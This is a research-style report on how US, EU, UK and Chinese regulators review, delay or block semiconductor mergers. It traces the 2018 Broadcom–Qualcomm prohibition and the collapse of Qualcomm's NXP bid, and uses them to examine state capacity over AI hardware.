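# Blocked chip mergers and what they show about governments' power over AI hardware

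## How governments can stop a chip merger, and what state capacity means

Semiconductors, or chips, do the computing in phones, cars, weapons and the data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI). Chip companies often buy one another, and a large purchase usually needs approval from several governments. Between 2018 and 2026 governments stopped, delayed or attached conditions to some of the largest deals. In 2018 President Donald Trump prohibited the chip company Broadcom from buying Qualcomm, an American rival. A few months later Qualcomm gave up on buying the Dutch chipmaker NXP because China had not approved the deal. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI processors, abandoned its bid for the British chip designer Arm in 2022 after American, British and European regulators objected.

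Many proposals for making AI safer would have governments act on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. To do this, a government would need to know who holds the chips, decide in time, enforce its decision and deal with other governments that disagree. Several governments have already had to do much of this when reviewing chip mergers involving some of the same companies.

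### The chain behind an AI chip

Engineers lay out an AI chip's billions of transistors with specialised software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Many start with blocks that another company has designed and licenses out, the best known being Arm's processor designs. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD add their own work, and most own no factories. A contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, builds the circuits on wafers, thin polished discs of silicon that about five companies supply in quantity. The manufacturer needs machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes to produce the finest patterns. The chips then go into servers, which data centre operators house and power. Networking equipment links thousands of servers so that they can work on one AI model, and cloud companies sell access to AI developers.

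The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, finds high barriers to entry along the chip supply chain and often only a few suppliers at each level. One reason is that a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars. Another is that a company must redo much of its work to switch suppliers once it has designed a chip around one supplier's software or manufacturing process. Demand has also often exceeded supply, so a customer who loses one supplier may not find another.

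With so few suppliers, a merger can do damage in two ways. It can remove a competitor, or it can give the buyer control of something its rivals rely on, which the buyer may then withhold, degrade or make more expensive. Competition lawyers call the second kind of damage foreclosure. It was the central worry about Nvidia's bid for Arm, because many of Nvidia's rivals build on Arm's designs.

Governments also care where chip suppliers are located. Clifford Chance's *Semiconductor M&A Trends in 2022* (2022), a law firm's survey of chip deals, reports that the US share of world chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, and Europe's from 44% to 9%. After a decline like that, a government is unlikely to treat the sale of a remaining chipmaker as purely commercial.

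### Merger control

Governments have two main legal tools for stopping a chip merger, and one deal can face both in the same country. In merger control, a competition authority reviews whether a deal would harm competition, and can clear it, clear it with conditions or oppose it. The size of the companies usually triggers this review, whatever their nationality. In investment screening, a government reviews a foreign purchase for risks to national security or public order. The buyer's nationality and the target's line of business matter more than size in this review, and politicians usually make the final decision.

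In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department share merger control. Companies must report deals above a certain value and wait. According to the FTC, one agency takes the case, and the companies may close the deal after 30 days unless it sends them a "second request" for documents and data. They must then wait until both have substantially complied and, typically, another 30 days have passed. To stop the deal after that, the agency has to win a court order. The test, in the FTC's *How Mergers are Reviewed*, is whether a deal would "substantially lessen competition". The vast majority of deals pass at the first stage. Some of the rest end without a ruling because the companies give up once they learn that a challenge is likely.

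The European Commission, the EU's executive, can prohibit a merger without going to court. Companies can appeal its decision to the EU's General Court and then to its Court of Justice. According to the Commission's *Mergers procedures*, companies must notify it of a merger when their turnover passes set thresholds. The main threshold is met when the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million. They must also wait for clearance before merging, or risk a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

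Turnover is a poor guide to a company's importance when it is young and has valuable technology but few sales. The Commission tried to review deals involving such companies by accepting cases from national authorities that had no jurisdiction of their own. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal practice guide, the Court of Justice ended that in September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail. Many member states have since given their authorities power to call in smaller deals, which they can then refer to Brussels. The gap is mostly closed, but companies can no longer be sure that a small deal will escape review.

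Companies do not have to report mergers to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), but it can investigate an unreported deal that meets one of three tests, such as a target with UK turnover of at least £100 million. The CMA's guide *Mergers* (2025) describes a team that looks for such deals. The team called in nine of the 34 cases the CMA opened in 2025, down from 23 of 40 in 2024, according to Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat*. The CMA generally has four months after completion to act, and it can order a buyer to sell what it has bought.

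The CMA can open an in-depth inquiry only if it sees a realistic prospect that a merger will substantially harm competition. An independent group of three to five experts can then find against the deal only if it thinks such harm is more likely than not. The government confirmed in May 2026 that it would replace these groups with committees of the CMA's board, though the legislation was still to come, according to Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom*. Companies can challenge a decision before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which checks whether the CMA acted lawfully but does not rehear the case. The CMA may now wait to see what other authorities do when markets are global, a policy that matters for chips in particular, under the December 2025 edition of *Mergers*, its full procedural guidance.

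The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has run merger control in China since 2018. The National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market, so even two foreign companies must file with SAMR and wait for clearance if their Chinese turnover is high enough. Since January 2024, this has generally applied when at least two of the companies each have more than 800 million yuan of Chinese turnover and their combined turnover also exceeds a threshold. SAMR may also demand a filing below the thresholds if it has evidence that a deal could harm competition. Companies that close a harmful deal anyway face an order to undo it and a fine of up to 10% of the previous year's turnover. Companies can challenge a prohibition or a condition by asking for an administrative reconsideration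 and then suing.

The Chinese test is broader than the others and leaves room for industrial policy. SAMR asks whether a deal eliminates or restricts competition, but the law also requires it to weigh the effect on "the development of the national economy", and SAMR may approve an anticompetitive deal in the public interest. Yin (2023), in *What to Expect of Chinese Merger Control Reviews of Global Semiconductor Deals*, counts chips among the most heavily scrutinised sectors in China.

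Authorities more often change a deal than forbid it, by attaching conditions to their approval, known as remedies. A structural remedy requires the companies to sell something, such as a factory or a product line. A behavioural remedy requires them to promise conduct, such as continuing to supply rivals on fair terms. Someone has to monitor a behavioural remedy for years, while a sale needs little further oversight once it closes. SAMR, China's merger regulator, relies heavily on behavioural remedies. China Briefing's *China Merger Control Conditions* (2026) looked at five major approvals from 2025 and found conditions to protect Chinese customers and supply chain partners in almost all of them.

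### Investment screening

In the United States, the screening body is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), nine senior officials led by the Treasury secretary. It reviews purchases that could give a foreigner control of a US business and, since a 2018 law, some smaller stakes in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Filing is usually voluntary, but it is required for some deals, including some purchases of companies whose technology needs an export licence. Companies that don't file can still complete their deal, but the government can review it at any time afterward, while a cleared deal is largely safe from further action.

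CFIUS can negotiate or impose conditions on a deal, but only the president can prohibit one. To do so, the president must find that there is credible evidence the foreign owner might act to impair national security, and that no other law deals adequately with the risk. By August 2026 presidents had prohibited 11 transactions, four of them in semiconductors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). CFIUS has more influence than that count suggests. In 2025 alone, companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms.

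Courts have little part in this because federal law bars them from reviewing the president's findings. In 2014, in a suit by the Chinese-owned company Ralls over four wind farms, a federal appeals court ruled that the government had to give a buyer the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The ruling covered only the procedure, not the president's judgement about security.

The British government acquired a comparable power in January 2022, when the National Security and Investment Act took effect. Buyers of companies in 17 sensitive sectors need a minister's approval, and a deal that closes without it is void, according to the law firm Travers Smith. The minister considers what someone could do with the target, who the buyer is and how much control it would gain. A company can ask a court whether the decision was lawful but cannot reargue the merits, according to Ashurst's *Quickguide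 UK National Security and Investment control regime*.

The EU has no central veto of this kind. National governments screen investments, and their rules have varied widely. A new regulation will require every member state to screen foreign investment in a common list of sectors. It applies from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026), and the list includes semiconductors and AI, according to BCLP's *EU formally adopts revised FDI Screening Regulation*. States must also be able to examine unreported deals for at least 15 months after completion. National governments will keep the final decision, so a chipmaker with plants in three member states can still face three screening decisions.

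In China, the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, runs security reviews with the Ministry of Commerce. Foreign buyers must file before they carry out a deal in defence, or one that gives them control in fields such as key technologies and important information technology. Hogan Lovells' *China, People's Republic of* lists no right of appeal. In April 2026 the reviewers prohibited the American company Meta from buying Manus, a maker of AI agents, and ordered the deal unwound, even though Manus had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, reads the decision as a sign that Chinese officials will consider where a company's technology and staff came from, not just where its holding company is based. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, is inferring motives that the authorities did not publish in detail.

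### Review clocks

Each of these reviews has a legal time limit, but the rules for pausing or restarting that period often matter more than its length. Working days exclude weekends, so 90 working days is about 18 weeks.

| Review | Stages | Longest run by the rules | How it can take longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger control | 30 days, then 30 more once the companies have answered the second request | No fixed total | Time spent answering the request; agreed extensions |
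| EU merger control | 25 working days (35 with extension), then 90 (up to 125) | 160 working days | Talks before filing; pauses for missing information |
| UK merger control | 40 working days, then 24 weeks (up to 32) | About 40 weeks | Talks before filing; agreed extensions |
| China merger control | 30 days, then 90, then up to 60 | 180 days | Stop-the-clock power since 2022 |
| US investment screening (CFIUS) | 45 days, then 45 (60 in extraordinary circumstances), then 15 for the president | 120 days | Withdrawal and refiling |
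| UK investment screening | 30 working days, then 30, then 45 | 105 working days | Further period by agreement |
| China investment screening | 15 working days, then 30, then 60 | 105 working days | Extension in special circumstances |

China's 180-day limit on merger reviews used to constrain SAMR on paper, because companies may go ahead if it fails to decide in time. In practice, companies with a difficult case withdrew their filing before the deadline and filed again, which started a new 180 days. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new stop the clock mechanism under the amended Antimonopoly Law* describes them as often compelled to do so. A company that refused would have risked a prohibition.

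The 2022 amendment, which took effect that August, made the manoeuvre unnecessary. SAMR may now suspend the review clock when the companies have not supplied required documents, when new facts need checking, or when the companies ask for more time while it assesses conditions for approval. SAMR also judges whether the documents are complete, so it has considerable control over its deadline. It used the power in fewer than ten cases up to June 2023. By June 2026, China Briefing described suspensions as routine in the conditional approvals it studied. But around the time of Norton Rose Fulbright's count, nearly 90% of Chinese cases went through a simple procedure that typically took less than 20 days.

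Other authorities can also get more time to review a deal. The Commission's deadline starts running only when a filing is complete, so officials and companies do much of the work beforehand. CFIUS can let companies withdraw a notice and refile it, which starts a new 45-day period. In 2025 companies withdrew 58 notices during the investigation stage and refiled most of them.

### Why one missing approval can end a worldwide deal

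Buyer and target sign a merger agreement long before the buyer takes control. The agreement lists conditions that must hold at closing, normally including approval by particular governments. It also sets an outside date, after which either side may withdraw if the conditions remain unmet. Many agreements add a break fee, which the buyer owes the target if the deal fails for an agreed reason, such as a missing approval. The target wants the fee because during a long wait employees leave, customers hesitate, and the agreed price may come to look too low.

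Suppose two chip companies sign a merger agreement with an outside date 18 months away. The American agency clears the deal in month eight, and the European Commission clears it in month twelve. SAMR accepts the filing as complete in month seven, so its 180-day review would end in month thirteen, but it then suspends the review period for six months while it considers conditions. The outside date passes in month eighteen without a Chinese decision. The companies can extend the date if both agree, and they often do, but by then the target may prefer to take the fee and stay independent.

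Merging companies cannot close a deal everywhere except China, because the buyer acquires the target's shares as a whole and the purchase takes effect in every country where the target does business. Closing without China's approval would break Chinese law, and a company that sells a large part of its chips to Chinese customers has too much at stake to risk that. Qualcomm was in this position when it tried to buy NXP.

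An authority can therefore stop a merger by not ruling on it, without having to publish reasons or give the companies a prohibition to challenge in court. When a deal collapses at its outside date, outsiders often cannot tell whether officials meant to block it, wanted better terms or were slow.

### State capacity and five tests of it

Governments with the same merger law could get very different results from it if they differ in state capacity. Political scientists use this term for a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, as opposed to its formal authority to make them.

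The sociologist Michael Mann gave an influential account of state capacity in his 1984 essay *The Autonomous Power of the State*. He distinguished despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society, from infrastructural power, which is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. An emperor might be able to execute people at will but unable to collect taxes in a distant province. Leaders of a modern democracy have to negotiate much more, but their government can collect taxes across the whole country.

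The political scientist Theda Skocpol, in her introduction to *Bringing the State Back In* (1985), defined state capacity as the ability to implement official goals, especially against the opposition of powerful social groups or in unfavourable economic circumstances. It rests on control of territory, skilled and loyal officials, and money. She also stressed that a state can be strong in one field and weak in another. An overall ranking of states by strength therefore explains little about how any one of them would handle a chip merger.

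Both writers were mainly concerned with a state and the society inside its borders. A chip merger often involves companies based elsewhere and other governments that can also veto the deal, so a measure of state capacity needs to include them. Five tests do this, each with one question.

- Legal reach: does the law let the government act on this deal and these companies? Illumina showed a limit here, because the Commission had the will and the staff but no jurisdiction.
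- Information: do officials learn of the deal, and understand it, early enough to act? Compulsory filing does much of this work. Where filing is voluntary, officials have to go looking.
- Speed: can the government decide before the companies close or the technology moves on? A fast clearance and a fast prohibition both pass, and a review that outlasts the deal by accident does not.
- Follow-through: after the decision, does anyone make sure that the companies comply? CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions at the end of 2025. Presidents, meanwhile, never enforced two of the 11 prohibitions, the ones against the Chinese company ByteDance over the video app Musical.ly and against Nippon Steel over U.S. Steel.
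- Strength against other states: does the decision hold when another government wants the opposite? For a worldwide merger this is lopsided. One refusal is usually enough to stop a deal, while a government that wants the deal to happen needs every other authority with a veto to agree.

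## Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm, stopped by the US president in 2018

Qualcomm, a San Diego company, designs the chips that connect phones to mobile networks and licenses its wireless patents to much of the phone industry. Broadcom makes chips for networking equipment, phones and data centres. In November 2017 it bid for Qualcomm in what would have been the largest technology takeover up to then, according to Goodwin's *President Trump Blocks Broadcom's Bid to Take Over Qualcomm* (2018). President Trump prohibited the takeover on national security grounds on 12 March 2018, before Qualcomm's shareholders had voted or the two companies had signed anything.

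CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign purchases, had a say only because Broadcom counted as foreign. Broadcom's managers worked in San Jose, California, but its parent company was legally based in Singapore. The parent had left the United States in 2015 for tax reasons, according to Fortune (2018). On 2 November 2017 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, announced at the White House that the parent would become American again, and Trump praised the company. The promise was also useful to Broadcom because its $5.5 billion purchase of Brocade, an American maker of networking equipment, had run into opposition. Broadcom completed that deal after promising to move, according to Freshfields' *President Trump blocks Broadcom takeover of Qualcomm despite re-domiciliation efforts* (2018).

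### A hostile bid and a shareholder vote

Four days after the White House announcement, Broadcom offered $70 for each Qualcomm share, 28% above the price before rumours of a bid. Broadcom (2017) valued the deal at about $130 billion, including $25 billion of net debt. Qualcomm's board rejected the offer a week later, so Broadcom began a proxy contest, a campaign to collect shareholders' votes and replace a company's directors. It first put up 11 candidates and later cut the list to six, still enough for a majority. If elected, they could accept the merger agreement that Broadcom had already drafted. The vote was set for Qualcomm's annual meeting on 6 March 2018.

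Broadcom raised its offer to $82 a share on 5 February. The offer required Qualcomm not to delay its shareholder meeting past 6 March, and Broadcom (2018) said it would drop the bid immediately after the meeting unless it had won the vote or signed an agreement. It also offered a break fee if regulators stopped the deal. Computing's *Broadcom acquisition of Qualcomm would risk US national security* put the fee at $8 billion. Qualcomm's board (2018) rejected the offer because it thought the price was too low and the protection against regulatory risk too weak. Later that month, Qualcomm raised its own bid for the chipmaker NXP from $110 to $127.50 a share. Broadcom complained that this transferred $6.2 billion to NXP's shareholders, and cut its offer to $79 on 21 February.

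Meanwhile, on 29 January, Qualcomm had asked CFIUS to review Broadcom's campaign for votes. Buyer and target normally file a notice together, but Qualcomm filed alone. Fortune reported that Broadcom later accused Qualcomm of filing "secretly". Broadcom must have known about the case before the meeting, though, because it wrote to CFIUS about it on 21 February and 2 March.

Politicians were pressing the committee too. Senator John Cornyn, who was sponsoring a bill to strengthen CFIUS, wrote to the Treasury secretary on 26 February. He argued that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research on 5G, the mobile network standard then about to launch, making room for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Treasury made its own version of the argument a week after his letter, which is described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Broadcom's Blocked Acquisition of Qualcomm*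 (2018). Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom Qualcomm Fight* (2018) attributes the committee's intervention partly to this pressure from Congress.

### From the interim order to the prohibition

On Sunday 4 March, two days before the vote, Treasury filed its own notice, which widened the case from the campaign for votes to the whole takeover. The same day, CFIUS issued its *Interim Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Qualcomm, Inc. by Broadcom Limited* (2018), which required Qualcomm to postpone the meeting for 30 days and barred it from accepting any merger agreement with Broadcom. Broadcom had to give the committee five business days' notice before taking any step towards moving its legal home to the United States. The next day, CFIUS modified the order, telling Qualcomm to open the meeting on 6 March as planned and adjourn it immediately, which moved the vote to about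 5 April.

Broadcom responded publicly on 7 March, promising to maintain Qualcomm's 5G research and to finish its own move to the United States by 6 May. Tech Monitor reported that Broadcom then brought the move forward to 3 April, which would have made it an American company two days before the vote could resume.

On 11 March, CFIUS wrote again to say that its investigation had confirmed its concerns and that Broadcom had acted on the move without proper notice "on at least three separate occasions", as quoted in Fox Business' *Broadcom's hostile bid for Qualcomm confirmed as a security risk*. The committee added that it would consider sending the case to the president unless it received information that changed its view. Broadcom denied breaking the order, according to Business Standard. On the morning of 12 March, Tan went to the Pentagon to argue for the deal, and Trump prohibited it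 the same day.

The president's order, *Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* (2018), also covered any "substantially equivalent" deal, so Broadcom could not have tried again by switching to an American parent company. Trump barred all 15 of Broadcom's potential candidates from standing for Qualcomm's board. Both companies had to certify every week that they were complying, until they could certify that the bid had been abandoned. Broadcom withdrew its offer two days after the order. The prohibition came 42 days after Qualcomm's notice and only eight days after Treasury's own.

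### Treasury's argument about 5G

The fullest public account of the government's reasons is the letter that the Treasury Department (2018) sent to both companies' lawyers on 5 March. Aimen Mir, who signed it, wrote that a significant part of the concerns was classified. In unclassified terms, they involved Broadcom's relationships with foreign third parties and its business plans for Qualcomm. Mir focused on the plans, arguing that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and that Qualcomm would then lose influence over 5G standards to Chinese companies, which would harm American security.

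Standards matter because phones and base stations from different makers have to work together. Companies agree on the technical specifications in international bodies, where each proposes techniques it has developed. If a specification includes a patented technique, everyone who builds compliant equipment needs a licence for that patent, which is known as standard-essential. A company that does more research can offer more techniques, and so collects more royalties and has more say over the next version. Mir wrote that Qualcomm typically ranked second only to Intel among chip companies in research spending, had been a leading participant in setting the 3G and 4G standards, and led in 5G.

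The evidence that Broadcom would cut the research was more mixed. Mir pointed to cuts after Broadcom's earlier acquisitions, to statements by Broadcom that suggested a "private equity"-style approach, and to $106 billion of borrowing for the deal. He also cited press reports that Broadcom had spent six times as much on acquisitions as on research over a dozen years. That ratio is weak evidence, since a company can buy many businesses and still fund their research. The debt is a better argument. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, $106 billion costs about $4.2 billion a year, while Broadcom had projected yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $23 billion for the combined company, including NXP and cost savings. The debt would have put real pressure on research spending, but it would not have made cuts unavoidable.

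Broadcom responded with a statement on 7 March, promising to maintain the resources Qualcomm devoted to 5G and to create a $1.5 billion fund to train American engineers. In a letter to Congress on 9 March, Tan also promised to spend $3 billion a year on research and engineering in the United States and not to sell critical national security assets to foreign companies. Panchadar noted for Reuters that Broadcom did not say how these sums compared with current spending. Qualcomm alone was then spending more than $5 billion a year on research worldwide, so the $3 billion did not rule out cuts. CFIUS could have tried to make the promises binding, but they would have been hard to police, since a company can meet a budget target while its best engineers leave.

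Treasury also worried about Qualcomm's patent licensing, which paid for much of its research. Tan had called the licensing model "broken" without explaining how he would change it, and Mir wrote that changes would probably reduce research spending. So in March 2018 CFIUS was treating a business practice as a security asset while the FTC considered it illegal. The FTC had sued Qualcomm in January 2017 to force changes to the model, alleging that it broke competition law, which Qualcomm (2017) denied. The R Street Institute's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, a brief filed in that case, argues that monopolistic patent licensing can itself damage national security, and that competition tends to strengthen it. The FTC won at trial in 2019 but lost on appeal in 2020 (Cleary Gottlieb, 2020), and Qualcomm's model survived.

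The least certain part of the argument is how much Huawei would have gained if Qualcomm had weakened. Mir expected Chinese companies to compete hard to fill the gap, and noted that Huawei owned about 10% of the essential 5G patents. But Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea were also major contributors to 5G. Mir did not discuss them, though some of Qualcomm's influence would probably have gone to them.

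Mir's public explanation of the harm to security was also incomplete. A patent in a standard earns royalties but gives its owner no access to anyone's network. American fears about Huawei concerned its equipment, which a hostile government might use for spying or sabotage. Patents and equipment are connected, since royalties help to pay for equipment development and influence over a standard can shape its security features. But that connection is slow and indirect, and a country can keep Huawei's equipment out of its networks whoever owns the patents.

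Mir also raised a more conventional concern. Qualcomm was the only source for classified contracts it held with the Defense Department, and a new owner might have disrupted supply. CFIUS often addresses this concern by requiring the buyer to guarantee supply, and Mir did not explain why that would have been inadequate.

These gaps did not make the prohibition unlawful. The president needed only credible evidence that Broadcom "might" act to impair national security, and a plausible forecast could meet that standard. The classified material may also have been stronger than the public case.

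### Whether an American Broadcom would have been different

Freshfields objected that an American buyer could have borrowed as much and cut the same research, and CFIUS could not have stopped it. If the danger was a weaker Qualcomm, the buyer's nationality mattered little. Broadcom also argued that it was foreign only on paper. In his letter to Congress, Tan wrote that 90% of its shareholders were in the United States, nearly all of its directors were American citizens, and more than half of its workforce was American. No Chinese company was bidding, and Dechert's *Trump Administration Blocks Broadcom's Attempted Takeover of Qualcomm* points out that neither Treasury nor the president indicated whether they had considered Qualcomm's own business in China.

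The Federalist Society's *President Trump and CFIUS Were Right to Halt Broadcom's Hostile Takeover Attempt* argues in reply that moving Broadcom's legal home to the United States would not have removed its foreign ties. If the move had been enough to escape review, any foreign company could register in the United States and then bid for a defence contractor such as Raytheon. This is a good reason not to let a company avoid a review by moving halfway through it, but it does less to explain why an owner with foreign ties would cut research more deeply than any other heavily indebted owner. Only Broadcom's relationships with foreign third parties could explain that, and Treasury kept the details secret.

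The planned move explains the government's hurry. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *The President and CFIUS Expand Exercise of CFIUS Authority* (2018) notes that the committee might have lost its power over the deal once Broadcom became American. A full legal review could have ended too late for the government to act. The demand for five business days' notice gave officials time to decide before the move.

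### What was unusual about the intervention

This was the fifth time a president had prohibited a deal after a CFIUS review, by Goodwin's count, and the third time in 16 months that the deal involved semiconductors. In December 2016 Barack Obama stopped Chinese investors from buying the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip production equipment. In September 2017 Trump stopped Canyon Bridge, a Chinese-backed private equity fund, from buying the American chip designer Lattice. A fourth chip order, in 2026, was against HieFo, whose purchase had already closed.

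In both earlier cases the committee reviewed a signed agreement with a willing seller, but Broadcom had only made an offer and campaigned for shareholders' votes. CFIUS's regulations already counted acquiring shareholders' proxies as a transaction, but Kirkland & Ellis thought there was a respectable argument that the committee had exceeded its authority. In practice, the case gave targets of hostile bids a new defence. Qualcomm's directors, who stood to lose their seats, brought the case and supplied much of the early information. Their lawyers at Covington (2018) afterwards advertised that they had "secured" the president's order, and listed a public policy team alongside the CFIUS specialists. CFIUS heard from both sides, but it learned of the risk from a company with a strong interest in stopping the bid.

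The ban on Broadcom's board candidates interfered more in Qualcomm's affairs than a ban on the merger alone would have. Shareholders could not elect any of them, even if the new directors would have kept Qualcomm independent. The government banned the candidates because it saw the election as Broadcom's means of taking control.

The reason for blocking the deal was also new. Screening had usually focused on what a foreign owner might steal, leak or shut off, but here the fear was that an ordinary commercial decision might help China indirectly. Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector* interpreted this as extending the committee's attention to deals only indirectly connected to China. A forecast of such indirect harm is hard to disprove, since the only real test would be to let the deal go ahead.

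Broadcom had little chance of successfully challenging the order in court. In *Ralls v. CFIUS*, the buyer won procedural rights because it already owned the wind farms when Obama ordered it to sell them, and the Constitution protected that property. Broadcom had only proposed to buy Qualcomm, so it had no such property. It had also received Treasury's unclassified reasons a week before the order and had answered them in that time. A suit over procedure would have been weaker than Ralls', and one over the forecast would have faced the ban on judicial review of the president's findings.

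### The 2018 reform and the committee's work now

Cornyn's bill became law in August 2018 as the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). It extended CFIUS review to smaller stakes in sensitive companies and to purchases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites. It made some filings compulsory and created the declaration, a short filing that CFIUS assesses within 30 days. The first stage of a full review grew from 30 to 45 days. The law also let the agencies charge filing fees and hire staff outside the usual civil service competition.

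FIRRMA lets the committee suspend a pending deal while reviewing it. In the Qualcomm case, in March 2018, the committee had relied on its general power to impose conditions. Companies that want to challenge the committee must now do so in the federal appeals court in Washington. FIRRMA also extended the committee's jurisdiction to arrangements designed to evade review, but not to American buyers, so Freshfields' objection still holds. A domestic company could buy a chip designer with borrowed money and cut its research without CFIUS having any say.

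CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, made up of 207 full notices and 140 declarations, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). *National Security* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports that this was the first rise since a peak of about 440 in 2022. CFIUS cleared 67% of transactions within the 30 days for a declaration or the first 45 days for a notice, according to MLex's *CFIUS annual report says it cleared two-thirds of covered transactions* (2026). Full notices often take longer, and 114 of the 207 went on to an investigation, according to MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*. The committee attached conditions to 12% of notices, the same share as in 2024, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026).

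The clearance rate leaves out days when the government was closed. A shutdown in late 2025 disrupted the committee's work for about a month and a half, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026). FIRRMA pauses the legal deadlines during a lapse in funding, so the committee can still act afterward, but companies with pending deals have to wait. Treasury expects to open a fast track in 2027 that will vet frequent investors in advance, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*.

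## Qualcomm's bid for NXP and later deals that waited on China

Trump's order of March 2018 kept Qualcomm independent and left it free to finish buying NXP, a Dutch company that sells chips mainly to carmakers and to makers of payment cards and access passes. Qualcomm had agreed to the purchase in October 2016 because it earned most of its money from phones and wanted a bigger business elsewhere. At the final price of about $44 billion, the deal would have been the chip industry's largest ever (Meyer 2018, *U.S. and China Talk Up Qualcomm-NXP Merger*). It collapsed in July 2018 because China had neither approved nor prohibited it.

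### The refiling, ZTE and the first tariffs

*Qualcomm won't revive NXP acquisition bid* (Baker and Roumeliotis, 2018) explains that the deal needed China's approval because both companies, though not Chinese, did business there. Qualcomm made roughly two-thirds of its revenue from customers in China. Regulators in the United States, Japan and the European Union had all approved the deal, according to China Economic Review's *China now "open" to Qualcomm-NXP deal as tensions with US ease*. The European Commission did not approve it until January 2018 and attached conditions, some of them about licensing NXP's contactless technology, so the deal did raise competition questions.

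In April 2018 China's Ministry of Commerce, which was about to hand merger control over to SAMR, asked the companies to withdraw their filing and submit it again. Qualcomm (2018) announced that they had done so and had extended the deadline for closing the deal from 25 April to 25 July. The Chinese review had taken so long that the companies also had to file again in Washington, because US merger clearance lasts only a year. Their second US waiting period ended on 17 April.

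On 16 April the US Commerce Department had barred American companies from selling parts or software to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for seven years. ZTE had admitted in 2017 to illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and the department found that it had then lied about disciplining the staff involved. The company depended on American chips, including Qualcomm's, and stopped its main operations within a month. After Trump intervened, ZTE agreed in June to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership. The department lifted the ban on 13 July.

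The first American tariffs of the trade war had taken effect a week earlier, on 6 July, at 25% on $34 billion of Chinese goods. China imposed tariffs on American goods of the same value that day. If Chinese officials were withholding approval of the NXP deal only to help ZTE, they no longer had that reason after 13 July, but the tariffs gave them a new one.

On 25 July Qualcomm's chief executive, Steve Mollenkopf, said that the company would end the agreement when it expired that night, "pending any new material developments" (Qualcomm, 2018). There were none, so Qualcomm terminated the purchase, paid NXP a $2 billion break fee and announced that it would buy back $30 billion of its own shares (Qualcomm, 2018).

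### How the contract expired before the review

The refiling gave the Chinese reviewers a new 180-day period, which would have ended in mid-October if they had accepted the filing at once. The contract expired on 25 July, roughly 100 days after the refiling. Even the first two stages of the Chinese review, 30 days and then 90, would have lasted until mid-August. The deal could therefore fail without any official missing a legal deadline or signing a prohibition.

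The companies had chosen the July date themselves and could have extended it again, but both had reasons not to. NXP's shareholders had been waiting 21 months for their money. Qualcomm's directors had just survived Broadcom's campaign to replace them, and they had told investors that the company would buy back shares if the purchase fell through. Another extension would also have given the Chinese reviewers more time without requiring them to reach a decision.

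The companies bore almost all the costs of delay. A buyer in Qualcomm's position pays the break fee whatever the regulator's reason for not ruling, and it also pays its bankers and lawyers and keeps its financing ready. The regulator loses nothing by waiting, and its bargaining position improves as the deal's deadline approaches, because a company facing a $2 billion fee will offer more to avoid it.

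A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said publicly in April 2018 that Qualcomm's proposed remedies would have difficulty solving the competition problems. But the ministry published no decision naming the markets the deal would harm or the remedies that would have been enough, so outsiders could not check its objection against the European one.

### Xi Jinping's offer in December 2018

On 1 December 2018 Trump and Xi met over dinner in Buenos Aires and agreed on a truce. Trump would not go ahead with a planned January increase to 25% in tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods, and China would buy a "very substantial" amount of American products while the two sides negotiated for 90 days, according to The Globe and Mail's *U.S., China declare 90-day halt to new tariffs, White House says* (2018). The White House statement also said Xi was "open to approving the previously unapproved Qualcomm-NXP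 deal" if it came to him again, as quoted in Caixin Global's *Xi Open to Blessing Qualcomm-NXP Deal if Presented Again, U.S. Says* (2018).

Qualcomm replied to the offer by saying that the deadline had passed and that it considered the matter closed, according to Caixin Global's *Qualcomm Rules Out Renewed NXP Bid After China Opens Door* (2018).

The statement is still the best public evidence about why the approval never came. The markets for car chips and mobile chips had hardly changed between July and December, so an objection based purely on competition should still have applied in December. If Xi could offer approval alongside purchases of farm goods, the decision was at least partly his. However, the White House had reason to present the dinner as a success, and Xi was conceding very little because the deal had already been abandoned. He may also have been offering to overrule reviewers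 who had honest objections, rather than to reverse an earlier order to stall. The statement is therefore good evidence that China's leadership could decide the outcome, but weaker evidence that it had caused the delay.

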